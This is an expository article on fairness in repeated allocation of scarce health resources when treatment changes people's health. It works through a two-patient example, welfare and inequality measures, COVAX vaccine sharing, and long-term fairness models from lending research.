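# Fairness in repeated allocation when each decision changes people's health

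## How allocation changes when treatment alters health

Repeated allocation is the division of a scarce resource over many rounds, as when a clinic assigns one infusion slot a week or a ministry divides monthly vaccine shipments between regions. Computer scientists, operations researchers, health economists and philosophers have all asked what makes such a series of decisions fair. The question is harder in health care because both treatment and waiting change patients' health, so the clinic's choice this month affects how ill its patients are next month.

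Feedback occurs when a decision changes health, behaviour or records, and so changes later decisions and later measurements of fairness. Much of the research on fair algorithms leaves out feedback. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual approach as static, because it measures fairness at one point in time and often assumes that people and their surroundings stay constant. If a health service measures fairness only at the end of the year and finds a gap between two groups of patients, it cannot tell how much of that gap was caused by its own decisions and how much already existed.

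Models that include feedback have a group of people and a budget, which is the number of treatments available in each period. Each person has a health state, a number or category that describes their health at a given time. A transition model specifies how a person's health state in the next period depends on their current state and the treatment decision. An allocation rule, which technical papers call a policy, determines who receives treatment based on what the decision-maker knows at the time. The horizon is the number of future periods that the rule takes into account.

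### Doughnuts and medicine

The effect of feedback is easiest to see by comparison with a good that has none. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) uses doughnuts. Three children share 24 of them, handed out one at a time, and each doughnut is gone almost as soon as a child receives it. The result can be judged by counting at the end. Eight each is fair, while six, eight and ten is unfair to the child who got six. In the paper's simulated version, a shop bakes one doughnut per step, and each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8. The server's choice doesn't affect who turns up next or how much anyone needs the next doughnut, so the order of service makes no difference to the final count.

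Treatment changes a patient's health, and so does going without it. The same paper comes close to this point with a vaccine example. Two countries share 80,000 doses. One plan sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months, then 20,000 a month to the second for two months. The other sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under both plans, but the second plan may seem fairer, particularly if early access means fewer people fall ill. In a model that tracks only doses, the plans differ only if fairness is checked before the end. If the model also tracks health, the harm from waiting appears in the second country's health state by the third month.

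Zhang and Liu's survey, *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms* (2020), separates decisions that change the underlying population from decisions that don't. A decision can have a lasting benefit for the person it helps without changing the population that later decisions face. In *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), a study of caseworkers in services such as homelessness support, one of two households receives a resource each period and its welfare rises. There is no feedback because no household returns, and the needs of the next two households follow the same distribution whatever the caseworker did before.

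*SCALES* (Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh, 2022) simulates a government deciding whether to subsidise a citizen's health care, both as a single decision and as a sequence of decisions. In the single-decision version, health is a fixed attribute of the citizen, like employment. The sequential version has two people and ten time steps, and health changes with each decision.

### The model in words and symbols

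In a small example, patients A and B share one treatment a month. Health runs from 0 (death) to 10. A starts at 8 and B at 4. A treatment adds 2, up to a maximum of 10, and a month without it subtracts 1.

A common model for problems like this is the Markov decision process (MDP). At the start of each period, the decision-maker observes the state and chooses an action. The action and chance together produce a reward and the next state. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patients reached that state. *Markov decision processes* (2010), a tutorial for researchers in medical decision making, presents the MDP as a generalisation of standard Markov models that includes several decisions over time.

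Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, set out the formal version, which has five components:

- *S*, the set of states. In the example a state is a pair, A's health and B's health, and the starting state is (8, 4). There are 11 × 11 = 121 possible pairs.
- *D*, the set of possible decisions: treat A or treat B.
- *P*(*s′* | *s*, *d*), the probability that state *s′* follows state *s* after decision *d*. This is the transition model. From (8, 4), treating B leads to (7, 6) with probability 1.
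- *R*(*s*, *d*), the expected reward, for instance the patients' total health next month.
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts beside an immediate one.

An allocation rule π attaches a decision to every state, or a probability to every decision. Over a horizon of *T* periods, the best rule is the one that maximises the expected discounted total

E[*R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + … + γ^(*T*−1) *R*_*T*].

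The example leaves out chance, which keeps the arithmetic easy to follow. In a clinical model, outcomes would be random. An untreated patient might lose two points with probability ¼, one point with probability ½ and nothing with probability ¼. The decay, meaning the expected loss of health in a period without treatment, would still be 1.

A single reward does not show who benefits, so for questions of fairness, Alamdari and colleagues give each person a separate reward function, *R*₁ to *R*ₙ. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does the same for larger systems in which limited resources link the decisions about many people. It evaluates each person's expected total reward rather than only their sum.

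The rule "add 2 or subtract 1" is a special case of an equation from Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*. For person *i* with welfare level *U*ᵢ, they write

expected change in *U*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*U*ᵢ) − (1 − *a*ᵢ) *g*ᵢ(*U*ᵢ),

where *a*ᵢ is 1 if the person receives treatment and 0 if not, *f*ᵢ is the expected gain with treatment and *g*ᵢ is the decay without it. Someone who receives treatment gains *f* and also escapes *g*, so the effect of treatment is *f* + *g*. For A and B that comes to 3 points at any health from 1 to 8. At 10 it is only 1, because the patient has no room left to improve and merely avoids a loss. The equation was designed for quantities such as household income, and welfare in that model has no ceiling and no death. Health has both, and in the example both affect the outcome.

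An MDP is one of several options. Gohar and colleagues also describe models that stop after one round of feedback because other influences may dominate over longer periods. One round would be too short for A and B, as the first month's results show.

### Four months with two patients

Three ways of allocating the monthly treatment produce different histories. The sickest-first rule treats whoever currently has the lowest health state. Alternation treats people in turn, starting with A. The third plan treats A every month.

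| Month | Sickest-first | Alternating from A | Always A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A 8, B 4 | A 8, B 4 | A 8, B 4 |
| 1 | treat B: A 7, B 6 | treat A: A 10, B 3 | treat A: A 10, B 3 |
| 2 | treat B: A 6, B 8 | treat B: A 9, B 5 | treat A: A 10, B 2 |
| 3 | treat A: A 8, B 7 | treat A: A 10, B 4 | treat A: A 10, B 1 |
| 4 | treat B: A 7, B 9 | treat B: A 9, B 6 | treat A: A 10, B 0 (dead) |
| Treatments | A 1, B 3 | A 2, B 2 | A 4, B 0 |

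Under sickest-first, B receives three treatments and A receives one, and the gap in their health shrinks from four points to two. Under alternation, each receives two treatments and the gap ends at three points, with B worse off. An auditor who looked only at the treatment log would fault the sickest-first clinic, even though its patients ended up closer in health.

Always treating A looks perverse in a clinic, but Wu, Abebe and colleagues study a similar rule, which treats whoever is already best off. Earlier work on dividing managers' attention between projects called this rule "staying with a winner" and the sickest-first rule "putting out fires".

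The order of treatments affects the final result here, unlike with doughnuts. If each patient gets two of the four treatments, six orders are possible. B ends at 6 in all of them, while A ends at 10 in three, 9 in two and 8 in one. A's results differ because health is capped at 10, so a treatment adds only one point when A is at 9 and none when A is at 10. Alternating treatments starting with B instead of A avoids this waste and leaves A at 10 and B at 6.

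The conflict between equal treatment and equal health also fades with time, because it arises in the opening months, when the patients are still far apart. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) observes that decisions can steer a population towards states in which the decision-maker gives up less to be fair. A and B reach such a state after one month of sickest-first, when they stand at 7 and 6. From the second month onwards the rule amounts to taking turns, and B is never more than two treatments ahead, however long it runs.

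### From two results to one score

Ranking the histories takes two further choices. One is the status measure, the quantity compared between people when fairness is judged, such as treatments received, health gained or current health. The other is the welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's status into one score. For status values *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, Alamdari and colleagues list three well-known formulas:

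- the sum, *u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ, or utilitarian welfare;
- the minimum, min(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ), or maximin welfare, which many papers call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls;
- the product, *u*₁ × … × *u*ₙ, or Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash.

A point of health adds the same amount to the sum whoever gains it. The minimum depends only on the health of the worst-off person. The product grows with the total, but for a given total it is largest when everyone has the same amount, and it is zero if anyone's health is zero. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) places the sum and the minimum at opposite ends of a spectrum. Prioritarian views lie between them, giving extra weight to gains for the worse off while still counting everyone.

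The Gini index measures inequality alone. It is the average absolute difference between all pairs of people, divided by twice the mean:

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*ū*),

where *ū* is the mean. Zero means perfect equality. For two people the formula reduces to the gap between them divided by twice their total, and it cannot exceed 0.5. Two patients at health 1 have a Gini index of zero, exactly like two patients at health 9, so the index is no guide to how well people are doing. Gini welfare functions, a separate family, deal with this by adding up everyone's status with heavier weights for those who rank lower. The sum and the minimum are both special cases.

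| Score after four months | Sickest-first (A 7, B 9) | Alternating from A (A 9, B 6) | Alternating from B (A 10, B 6) | Always A (A 10, B 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of health | 16 | 15 | 16 | 10 |
| Minimum health | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Product of health | 63 | 54 | 60 | 0 |
| Gini index of health | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Gini index of treatments | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Each month one patient gains 2 and the other loses 1, so total health rises from 12 to 16 unless a patient reaches the ceiling or dies. The sum is therefore 16 under both sickest-first and alternation starting with B. Sickest-first scores better than that alternation on the minimum and the product, but alternation scores better on the Gini index of treatments, whichever patient goes first. All these scores describe the position after the fourth month. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with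 Long Horizons* (2025) notes that welfare functions traditionally judge one point in time, without regard to past allocations or expected future ones.

Some of these modelling choices determine which plan comes out best. Alternation does better if we count treatments, while sickest-first does better if we count final health. The length of the comparison also matters, because total health after one month is 13 under every plan and so cannot rank them. A longer period can be impractical. *Fairness over time in dynamic resource allocation with an application in Healthcare* (2021) points out that a schedule that reaches perfect fairness only after 10,000 daily decisions takes about 27 years to do so. Checking fairness along the way requires deciding how to combine results across people, time and chance, and *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) finds that four ways of doing this rank the same plans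 very differently. A clinic that wants equal treatment counts needs a fairness memory, a stored summary of what each person has received or experienced, because health states of 9 and 6 do not show who had which treatments. Modellers must also decide whether B still counts after dying, since averaging over only living patients gives the always-A plan a perfect 10. The assumed response to treatment may matter most. Suppose that when a patient's health is below 5, treatment keeps it steady but cannot improve it. Sickest-first then gives all four treatments to B and leaves both patients at 4, for a total of 8 and a product of 16. Alternating from A leaves A at 9 and B at 2, which is worse for B but raises the total to 11 and the product to 18.

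## What should be equal: treatments, gains or health

Alternation equalises A's and B's treatments and sickest-first narrows the gap in their health, so the clinic has to decide which quantity it wants to equalise. Much of the disagreement is between four status measures:

- resources received, meaning the treatments, doses or money each person gets;
- the chance of receiving them, meaning each person's probability of treatment before anyone knows who will get it;
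- health gained, either since the start or compared with what would have happened without treatment;
- health reached, either at one date or added up over a whole life.

### Four measures for two patients

The table applies all four measures to A and B, who start at 8 and 4. The last column shows a new plan in which a single coin toss decides who gets all the treatments.

| After four months | Sickest-first | Alternating from B | One coin toss |
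|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments received | A 1, B 3 | A 2, B 2 | A 4, B 0 or A 0, B 4 |
| Chance of treatment in month 1 | A 0, B 1 | A 0, B 1 | A ½, B ½ |
| Change in health since the start | A −1, B +5 | A +2, B +2 | A +2, B −4 or A −4, B +6 |
| Health reached | A 7, B 9 | A 10, B 6 | A 10, B 0 or A 4, B 10 |

The coin toss gives the patients equal chances, but B dies half the time. A new toss every month keeps the chances equal and cuts B's risk of death over the four months to 1 in 16. Over many months, a monthly lottery also evens out the patients' shares of treatment, but a patient who dies after a series of losses can't benefit from later draws.

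Some people still defend lotteries. In *Efficiency and Equity in Health*, Kelleher describes two groups of equal size whose members each have health worth 0.5 QALYs a year (a QALY is a year of life weighted by its quality). Treatment could raise one group to 0.8 or the other to 0.95, but not both. Maximising health means always choosing the second group. The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that the first group could get most of what the second could get, and that each person cares most about getting a substantial improvement. Some people therefore favour giving the groups equal chances, or chances in proportion to their possible gains, which would be 40% and 60%.

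Alternation starting with B equalises both treatments and gains, but only because a treatment is worth three points to either patient, compared with going without, and this order never wastes one at the ceiling. If a treatment were worth half as much to B, B would need twice as many to gain as much as A. Gains also depend on the baseline used to measure them, since sickest-first leaves A one point below the starting level but three points above where A would have been with no treatment.

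The smallest possible gap between A's and B's health after four treatments is two points, whatever the order. Tsuchiya and Dolan (2009) point out in *Equality of what in health?* that equal gains lead to equal health only if people start out equal. They asked 128 people in Sheffield to rank health programmes for two groups with life expectancies of 73 and 78, and 123 gave usable answers. One programme added two years to each group, another added three and one, and a third gave all four extra years to the worse-off group. When the groups were social classes, about half of the respondents ranked the programmes by how far they closed the gap, and fewer than one in ten by how equally they shared the gains. When the groups were men and women, over a third preferred equal gains. The sample was small and only 13% of those invited agreed to take part, but the answers suggest that people's choice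 of measure depends on why they think the gap exists.

In *Efficiency, Equity and Equality in Health and Health Care*, the health economist Anthony Culyer (2015) illustrates the general conflict by giving each of two groups a curve that relates spending to health, with each extra dollar adding less than the one before. The best combinations of health that a fixed budget can produce for the two groups form a "health frontier", on which one group can gain only if the other loses. Equal health, equal gains, equal spending and spending according to need generally lead to different points on the frontier, as does the rule that an extra QALY has the same value whoever receives it. Equal health, for example, usually requires unequal spending. No money is wasted at any of these points, so Culyer concludes that the conflict is between rival ideas of equity and not between equity and efficiency.

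### Why equal funding can leave unequal outcomes

A and B differ only in where they start. Populations also differ in how much health they get from a given amount of money, and when funding is repeated this second difference can outlast the first. Simonetto and Notarnicola (2022), in *Achievement and Fragility of Long-term Equitability*, model it with communities that receive money every year. Funding builds up welfare, such as the number of people a clinic can diagnose and cure, and part of that welfare decays each year as equipment wears out. For a community with one kind of funding and one outcome, and leaving out random errors, the model is

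*x*(next year) = *a x* + *b u*, and *y* = *c x*,

where *x* is welfare, *u* is the year's funding and *y* is the outcome, for instance life expectancy. The number *a* is the share of welfare that survives from one year to the next. It is below 1, so welfare shrinks towards zero if funding stops.

With the same funding every year, welfare settles at the level where each year's funding exactly replaces what decays. Setting *x* = *a x* + *b u* gives *x* = *b u* / (1 − *a*), and the long-run outcome is

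*y* = *G u*, where *G* = *c b* / (1 − *a*).

*G* measures how well a community converts steady funding into outcomes. If communities *i* and *j* receive equal funding, the gap between them is

*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ = (*G*ᵢ − *G*ⱼ) *u*.

Suppose *b* and *c* are 1 in both communities, but one keeps two-thirds of its welfare each year and the other keeps half. Then *G* is 3 in the first and 2 in the second. If each receives funding of 10, the outcomes are 30 and 20. With 15 each, the outcomes are 45 and 30, so both do better but the gap grows from 10 to 15. To equalise outcomes with the original budget of 20, the funder would give 8 to the first community and 12 to the second. Both would reach 24, and the total outcome would fall from 50 to 48.

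This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that decay is proportional to welfare, so the communities' starting positions eventually stop affecting the result. A and B instead lose one point a month whatever their health, so without a ceiling on health, alternating between them would preserve their original four-point gap indefinitely. The second is that the model is linear, so a dollar does as much good in a healthy community as in a sick one. With Culyer's flattening curves, a larger budget shared equally could narrow the gap if the healthier group had little left to gain.

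### Nine countries over ten years

Simonetto and Notarnicola then simulated a humanitarian organisation dividing health funding between nine countries in sub-Saharan Africa. They estimated each country's *G* by fitting a straight line to data on health spending per person and life expectancy from 1985 to 2015. The simulated budget rose steadily over ten years to 50% above its starting level. The organisation had to spend all of it, and no country could receive less than its initial health spending. It aimed to minimise the sum, over all nine countries, of the squared difference between each country's life expectancy and the average of its neighbours'. Simulated life expectancy rose faster in countries that started behind, such as Uganda, and more slowly in those already doing well, such as Kenya.

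The simulation assumes that health funding raises life expectancy. Simonetto and Notarnicola acknowledge that the data show a correlation and that nobody has proved causation in general, though they think it likely in low-income countries. A line fitted to thirty years of data also reflects anything else that changed as spending rose, such as incomes or schooling. A country's estimated *G* may be low because it used its money badly or because it had an epidemic.

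They next gave the organisation a second goal, equal funding, and varied its weight from 0 to 0.5 in a version of the model without errors. Even a small weight made life expectancy more unequal between neighbours, while the average hardly changed. They call equality of outcomes "fragile" for this reason. Some of the fragility may come from the units, because the formula adds squared differences in dollars to squared differences in years of life, and the funding term can dominate even when its weight is small.

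They also tested what happens when the organisation misjudges how well countries convert money into health. A fixed plan sets funding once from the estimates of *G*. A feedback plan starts with the same funding but adjusts it every year after measuring life expectancy. With accurate estimates, the fixed plan did slightly better because the feedback plan makes only one small correction a year. With errors of 5 to 10%, the feedback plan overtook it as the errors grew. Re-estimating *G* every year added little in this study but helped more in a second simulation, which covered health and education funding for 25 invented communities based on data from Malawi.

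In the Malawi simulation, thirteen communities wanted equal outcomes and twelve wanted equal funding. Some compromises between them also left both funding and outcomes more unequal after ten years than at the start. Simonetto and Notarnicola conclude that funding alone cannot deliver both kinds of equality unless communities become similar in *G*, which means changing how they turn money into health and schooling. All of this evidence comes from a simulation that uses the same linear equations as the planner's model, apart from added errors, so it shows that the conflict can be severe but not how severe it would be in the nine real countries.

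### The case for equal health

Culyer prefers equal health to the other measures. The argument has five steps:

1. Flourishing is an ultimate good.
2. Good health is normally necessary for flourishing.
3. There is no ethically acceptable reason to prefer that some people flourish more than others.
4. Health policy should therefore remove all avoidable inequalities in health.
5. People differ in their starting health and in how much care improves it, so removing these inequalities takes unequal amounts of care.

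Some people flourish despite terrible illness, which seems to count against the second step. Culyer replies that we admire them because they are exceptions. The fourth step is harder to defend. If health is necessary for flourishing but not sufficient, two equally healthy people can still flourish unequally. Necessity may also support a minimum level of health for everyone rather than equality above that minimum. Tsuchiya and Dolan compare health to food. In a commune where some members are close to starving, people may want everyone to be equally nourished, even if that takes unequal rations, but in a rich commune they may think equal rations are fair.

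The best-known objection to equality is that it can favour making some people worse off without helping anyone. Suppose the clinic treats A in the first two months and B in the last two. One of A's treatments is wasted at the ceiling, so A ends at 8 and B at 6. If the clinic instead alternates, starting with B, A ends at 10 and B at 6. The first order halves the gap by leaving A two points worse off, without helping B. Philosophers call this levelling down, and anyone who cares only about the gap has to approve of it.

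Culyer avoids this case by also requiring that resources be used cost-effectively, which rules out the wasteful plan. Egalitarians can also say that equality is one value among several and that A's lost health counts against that plan. Prioritarians have no reason to want the narrower gap, since B, the worse-off patient, ends at 6 either way. But some people don't find levelling down absurd. Tsuchiya and Dolan cite an earlier survey in which up to 20% of those interviewed could see a gain that went only to the better-off group as a change for the worse.

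Ruling out waste doesn't resolve cases where patients benefit little from treatment. In the variant where treatment can only hold B steady at 4, sickest-first leaves both patients at 4, while alternating, starting with A, leaves A at 9 and B at 2. Equality therefore makes B two points better off and A five points worse off, and no plan could spare A that loss without taking health from B. Culyer describes a similar case in which two groups are alike except that one lives in remote mountains, where treatment costs five times as much. For every patient treated there, five others go without. Culyer still favours equal health but describes the policy as giving "greater weight" to the health gains of less healthy groups. A weight of three or four would not justify treating the mountain patient, so the size of the weight matters a great deal.

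If treatment did nothing for B, B would die within four months whatever the clinic did. Treating A every month would leave a gap of ten points, and treating nobody would leave a gap of four. "Avoidable" in Culyer's fourth step has to rule out treating nobody, so it must mean avoidable by improving someone's health. Maximising health gains carries the opposite risk. Kelleher imagines an epidemic that threatens two groups, one of them disabled, when there is time to save only one group. Saving the disabled group produces fewer QALYs, so a health service that maximises QALYs would let that group die, which many people regard as discrimination.

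Simonetto and Notarnicola raise a further objection by asking whether it is fair to hold back countries such as Kenya in order to invest mainly in those that are worse off. In their simulation no country falls below its initial funding, so Kenya improves more slowly but doesn't lose what it had. Even so, some Kenyans die sooner than they otherwise would have. The strength of their complaint depends partly on why Kenya does better. If a government has earned its high *G* by running good clinics, equalising outcomes sends money away from the places that use it best and weakens the incentive to improve. If *G* reflects climate or inherited infrastructure, the complaint is weaker. The same questions arise when a planner aims for equal outcomes between groups of patients.

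### Sharing vaccines between countries

COVAX, an international scheme for buying and sharing COVID-19 vaccines, had to choose a status measure before it had any vaccine. For its first phase, it chose doses received per head. Under the plan that the World Health Organization (2020) published that September, every participating country would first receive doses for 3% of its population, enough in most countries for frontline health and care workers. The first phase would continue until each country had enough for 20%. Only then would COVAX consider risk, using the spread of the virus and the strength of each health system to decide which countries got further doses faster.

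WHO gave practical reasons for this. The virus was everywhere, and nobody knew when a vaccine would arrive or which regions would be worst hit by then. Fixed shares let countries and manufacturers plan ahead and gave countries a reason to join. WHO also expected 20% to cover most high-priority people in most countries, though it recognised that the share at risk varied. An annex by WHO's ethics working group listed several ways to allocate vaccine that could each count as fair, including by population, by need, by best outcome and at random. The group ranked the best outcome for ending the pandemic first and the greatest need second.

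Herzog, Norheim and colleagues (2021) argued in *Covax must go beyond proportional allocation of covid vaccines* that COVAX should count health from the beginning. They held that equal respect means giving equal consideration to different needs, not giving everyone the same amount. They objected to sending scarce doses to New Zealand, which had recorded 25 deaths, when countries such as Brazil and Mexico had far more to gain. Their alternative, the Fair Priority Model, would first send vaccines where each dose saved the most years of life. It would count those years against the same high life expectancy everywhere, so that a country would not lose priority because its people usually die younger. Later phases would also consider poverty and national income, and then transmission. The model measures health gains in order to maximize their total, not to equalize them across countries.

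Defenders of population shares argued mainly that countries would accept them and that they required less data. The twelve experts interviewed for *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* (Manriquez Roa, Holzer and colleagues, 2021) thought the 20% share had helped persuade countries to join, though some wanted COVAX to reconsider it because it ignored need. The Blavatnik School of Government's *COVAX Phase II challenges and opportunities* describes a negotiation exercise with more than 40 students in June 2021. The organisers rejected a formula based purely on need because they thought it would require more data than the world could reliably supply and that countries were unlikely to agree on what need meant. Herzog and colleagues had argued five months earlier that their measures were already widely used and that WHO's own second phase would need similar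 data. They also doubted that doses for 20% of the population would attract rich countries that could buy far more doses directly. But they accepted that population shares were much better than leaving countries to compete, and cited modelling in which such shares prevented nearly twice as many deaths as hoarding by the 50 richest countries.

COVAX's measure caused problems because it ignored doses that countries had obtained elsewhere. In March 2021, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, COVAX allotted Britain more than half a million doses, although almost half of Britain's people had already had a shot. Botswana, which had not started vaccinating, got 20,000 from the same batch. Britain has more than 25 times as many people as Botswana, so the shares were about equal per head. Later that year, Gavi's *Annex B* (2021) proposed considering each country's total vaccination coverage, including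 doses from outside COVAX. FDAnews' *COVAX Reallocates COVID-19 Vaccines to Countries with Lowest Coverage* reported that COVAX expected to deliver 75 million doses to 49 countries in one month under the new method. COVAX was now comparing how protected each population was, which is closer to comparing people's health than the resources they had received.

Gavi also proposed considering how quickly each country could use its doses, to avoid waste. This can work against equal coverage, because a country that loses many doses to broken refrigerators or a shortage of nurses needs more doses than its neighbours to vaccinate the same share of people, but gets fewer under a rule based on capacity. Most participants in the student negotiation opposed including logistical readiness in the formula because it would penalise the countries with the weakest health systems. They agreed instead on extra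 support to help those countries distribute vaccines, much as Simonetto and Notarnicola recommend raising a low *G* directly.

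## How today's decisions change the population measured tomorrow

A health service's decisions change the health states it will measure next time, whichever status measure it chooses. Together, these changes shift the distribution of health in each group of patients, and the new distribution determines who qualifies for treatment the following month. The next fairness test covers those patients instead of the ones who qualified before.

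*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) mentions a doctor who treats a patient to prevent complications that a computer program has predicted. If the treatment works, the program's later data will show fewer complications among similar patients. Researchers call such predictions performative, because acting on them changes the predicted outcomes. Developers can retrain the program on newer data, but earlier decisions have shaped those data too.

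### A test that passes every month

Suppose two districts, North and South, have 80 patients each. North's patients start at health 6 and South's at 4. As in the earlier variant, treatment adds 2 points for patients at 5 or above, up to a maximum of 10, and keeps patients below 5 at their current level. Patients lose 1 point for each month without treatment. Patients below 4 are too frail to qualify. Each month the clinic treats half of the eligible patients in each district, choosing by lot at each health level.

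| Month | Eligible (North, South) | Treated (North, South) | Share of eligible treated | Average health afterwards (North, South) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 6, 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 80, 80 | 40, 40 | ½, ½ | 6.5, 3.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 80, 40 | 40, 20 | ½, ½ | 7, 2.75 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 80, 20 | 40, 10 | ½, ½ | 7, 1.9 | 5.1 |

The clinic passes its test every month, but the gap in average health more than doubles. In the first month, the gap grows because treatment helps North's patients more than South's. From the second month, South's untreated patients are also too frail to qualify, so the test no longer includes them. By the third month, the clinic treats half of all North's patients and an eighth of South's.

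The first month's result follows from a short formula. If a share *p* of each group gets treatment, and *f* and *g* again stand for the gain with treatment and the decay without it, then

change in gap = *p*(*f*_North − *f*_South) + (1 − *p*)(*g*_South − *g*_North).

Here that is ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1 point. A parity test checks only that *p* is the same in both groups. It does not measure *f* or *g*, which determine whether the gap grows. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore treats long-term fairness as a separate requirement on people's states.

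### Delayed impact in lending

Research on delayed impact, the effect of a decision rule on people's later circumstances, grew out of lending. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether common fairness tests benefit disadvantaged groups. In their model a bank decides once who gets a loan, and borrowers' credit scores then rise or fall. The average change in group *j* is

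Δμ_*j* = Σ_*x* π_*j*(*x*) τ_*j*(*x*) Δ(*x*),

where π_*j*(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x*, τ_*j*(*x*) is the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(*x*) is the expected change in a borrower's score.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150. A loan raises the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it profits on average only if that chance is above four-fifths. Loans to people whose chance of repayment is between those two figures lose the bank money but help the borrowers on average, while loans to people below two-thirds hurt both. As the bank lends to more of a group, starting with the best scores, the group's average score rises, levels off and then falls.

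A bank that only maximises profit stops lending before further loans would lower a group's average score, provided that every loan it finds profitable also helps the borrower. Liu and colleagues compared this bank with one that had to lend at the same rate in both groups (demographic parity) and one that had to lend at the same rate to the people in each group who would repay (equality of opportunity). Either rule could raise or lower the disadvantaged group's average score.

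Demographic parity helps the disadvantaged group if it leads the bank to make somewhat more loans to that group, and harms the group if it leads to far too many. The danger is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small. For example, a bank might choose to lend to 60% of a large group and 20% of a small one. Demographic parity would make it lend to both at the same rate, which would be close to 60% because the large group brings in most of the profit. If lending to more than half of the small group lowers its average score, the rule harms that group.

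Equality of opportunity can also make a bank lend too little to the disadvantaged group when the bank already lends to a larger share of good borrowers in that group than in the other. Equalising the shares then means fewer loans. Both rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, since it then lends less than it should. Liu and colleagues found the same patterns when they applied the model to American credit scores from 2003, although they had to assume how loans would change those scores.

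Waiting does more harm in health care than in this model, which assumes that people who are refused a loan stay the same on average. Liu and colleagues give a version in which refusal also changes people's scores. If patients gain 2 points a month with treatment and lose 1 without it, as A and B do, a group's average health stays level only if a third of its members are treated each month. If a clinic can treat only a fifth of them, the average will fall by 0.4 points a month, whomever it picks. A falling average is therefore weaker evidence against a clinic's allocation rule than against a bank's.

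Their results still hold in that version if people with higher scores gain more from being selected, and if the profit-maximising rule doesn't lower the average. The first condition suits loans, because people with high scores usually repay. It fails for many treatments, which help the sick more than the healthy, so choosing the patients with the highest scores would not give the largest average gain. The warning about small groups applies mainly to treatments that can injure patients, such as risky surgery.

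### Where repeated decisions lead

One round of decisions doesn't show their long-term effect on a population. In 2020 a Google team led by Alexander D'Amour argued for simulating many rounds, and *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) presented software for doing so. According to *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), D'Amour's team simulated lending and found that a lender that met equality of opportunity harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while one that only sought profit did not.

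In the same year Zhang, Tu and colleagues, in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, worked out mathematically where repeated decisions lead. Each person in their model is either qualified or not, for instance able or unable to repay a loan. The decision-maker sees only an imperfect signal, such as a credit score, and maximises its immediate return. If α is the qualified share of a group, then

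next α = (1 − α) *g*₀ + α *g*₁,

where *g*₀ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified and *g*₁ is the chance that a qualified person stays so. Both depend on who gets accepted. If they settle at fixed values, so does the qualified share, at *g*₀ / (*g*₀ + 1 − *g*₁). With *g*₀ = 0.2 and *g*₁ = 0.9, two-thirds of the group end up qualified. If *g*₀ is only 0.1, half do.

Whether parity helps depends partly on what acceptance does to people. It may give them a "leg-up", making them more likely to be qualified next time, or it may reduce their motivation and have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues proved the following for cases where each rule leads to a single steady state:

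- If the signal works equally well for both groups but the groups respond differently to decisions, both parity rules narrow the long-run gap when the leg-up dominates and widen it when lost motivation dominates.
- If the groups would have become equal without any rule, both parity rules preserve that equality when the signal works the same way for both groups and break it when it doesn't.
- If the groups respond identically but unqualified people in one group tend to get lower scores, equality of opportunity narrows the gap, given a leg-up and a large enough gain from accepting qualified people. Demographic parity may narrow the gap or reverse it.

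If the groups respond too differently to decisions, no cut-off scores can make the groups equal. In that case, Zhang and colleagues recommend changing how the groups respond, for example by supporting people after a decision.

Treatment usually gives a leg-up, since treated patients are more likely to be well next month. But the model's case for parity under a leg-up may not carry over to health care, because its decision-maker wants to accept people who are already qualified, while a clinic usually wants to treat people who are ill. The results fit better where patients must be strong enough to benefit, as with organ transplants. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the chances of becoming or staying qualified are very hard to measure, and that small errors in them can reverse a conclusion. In a simulation based on criminal records, some populations kept swinging between high and low qualification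 rates.

There is little direct evidence from health care. *FairSense* (2025) includes a program that scores patients' risk from opioids, and found no earlier study of long-term fairness in such scoring. It checks its simulations against earlier analyses rather than real outcomes, so its opioid results were checked less thoroughly than its lending results.

### Eutopia and the people who apply less

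Zhang and colleagues assume that everyone faces a decision in every round. Real people choose whether to apply, and their choice may depend on earlier decisions. Palit and colleagues built this response into Eutopia, a lending simulator with 12,000 men and 12,000 women. They based starting wealth on an American income dataset, so men start with $13,200 more than women on average. The lender charges 18% interest, and a borrower who repays gains 17% of the loan. Default risks range from 5% to 25%, with the same average for men and women.

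A group applies more often when it is wealthy relative to the whole population, and for a short time after each approval. Refusals don't directly change how often a group applies, but a group with few approvals gets fewer of these temporary increases and falls behind in wealth, so it applies less often, though nobody leaves permanently. Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues model discouragement more directly in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, where simulated applicants can opt out after repeated unjust refusals.

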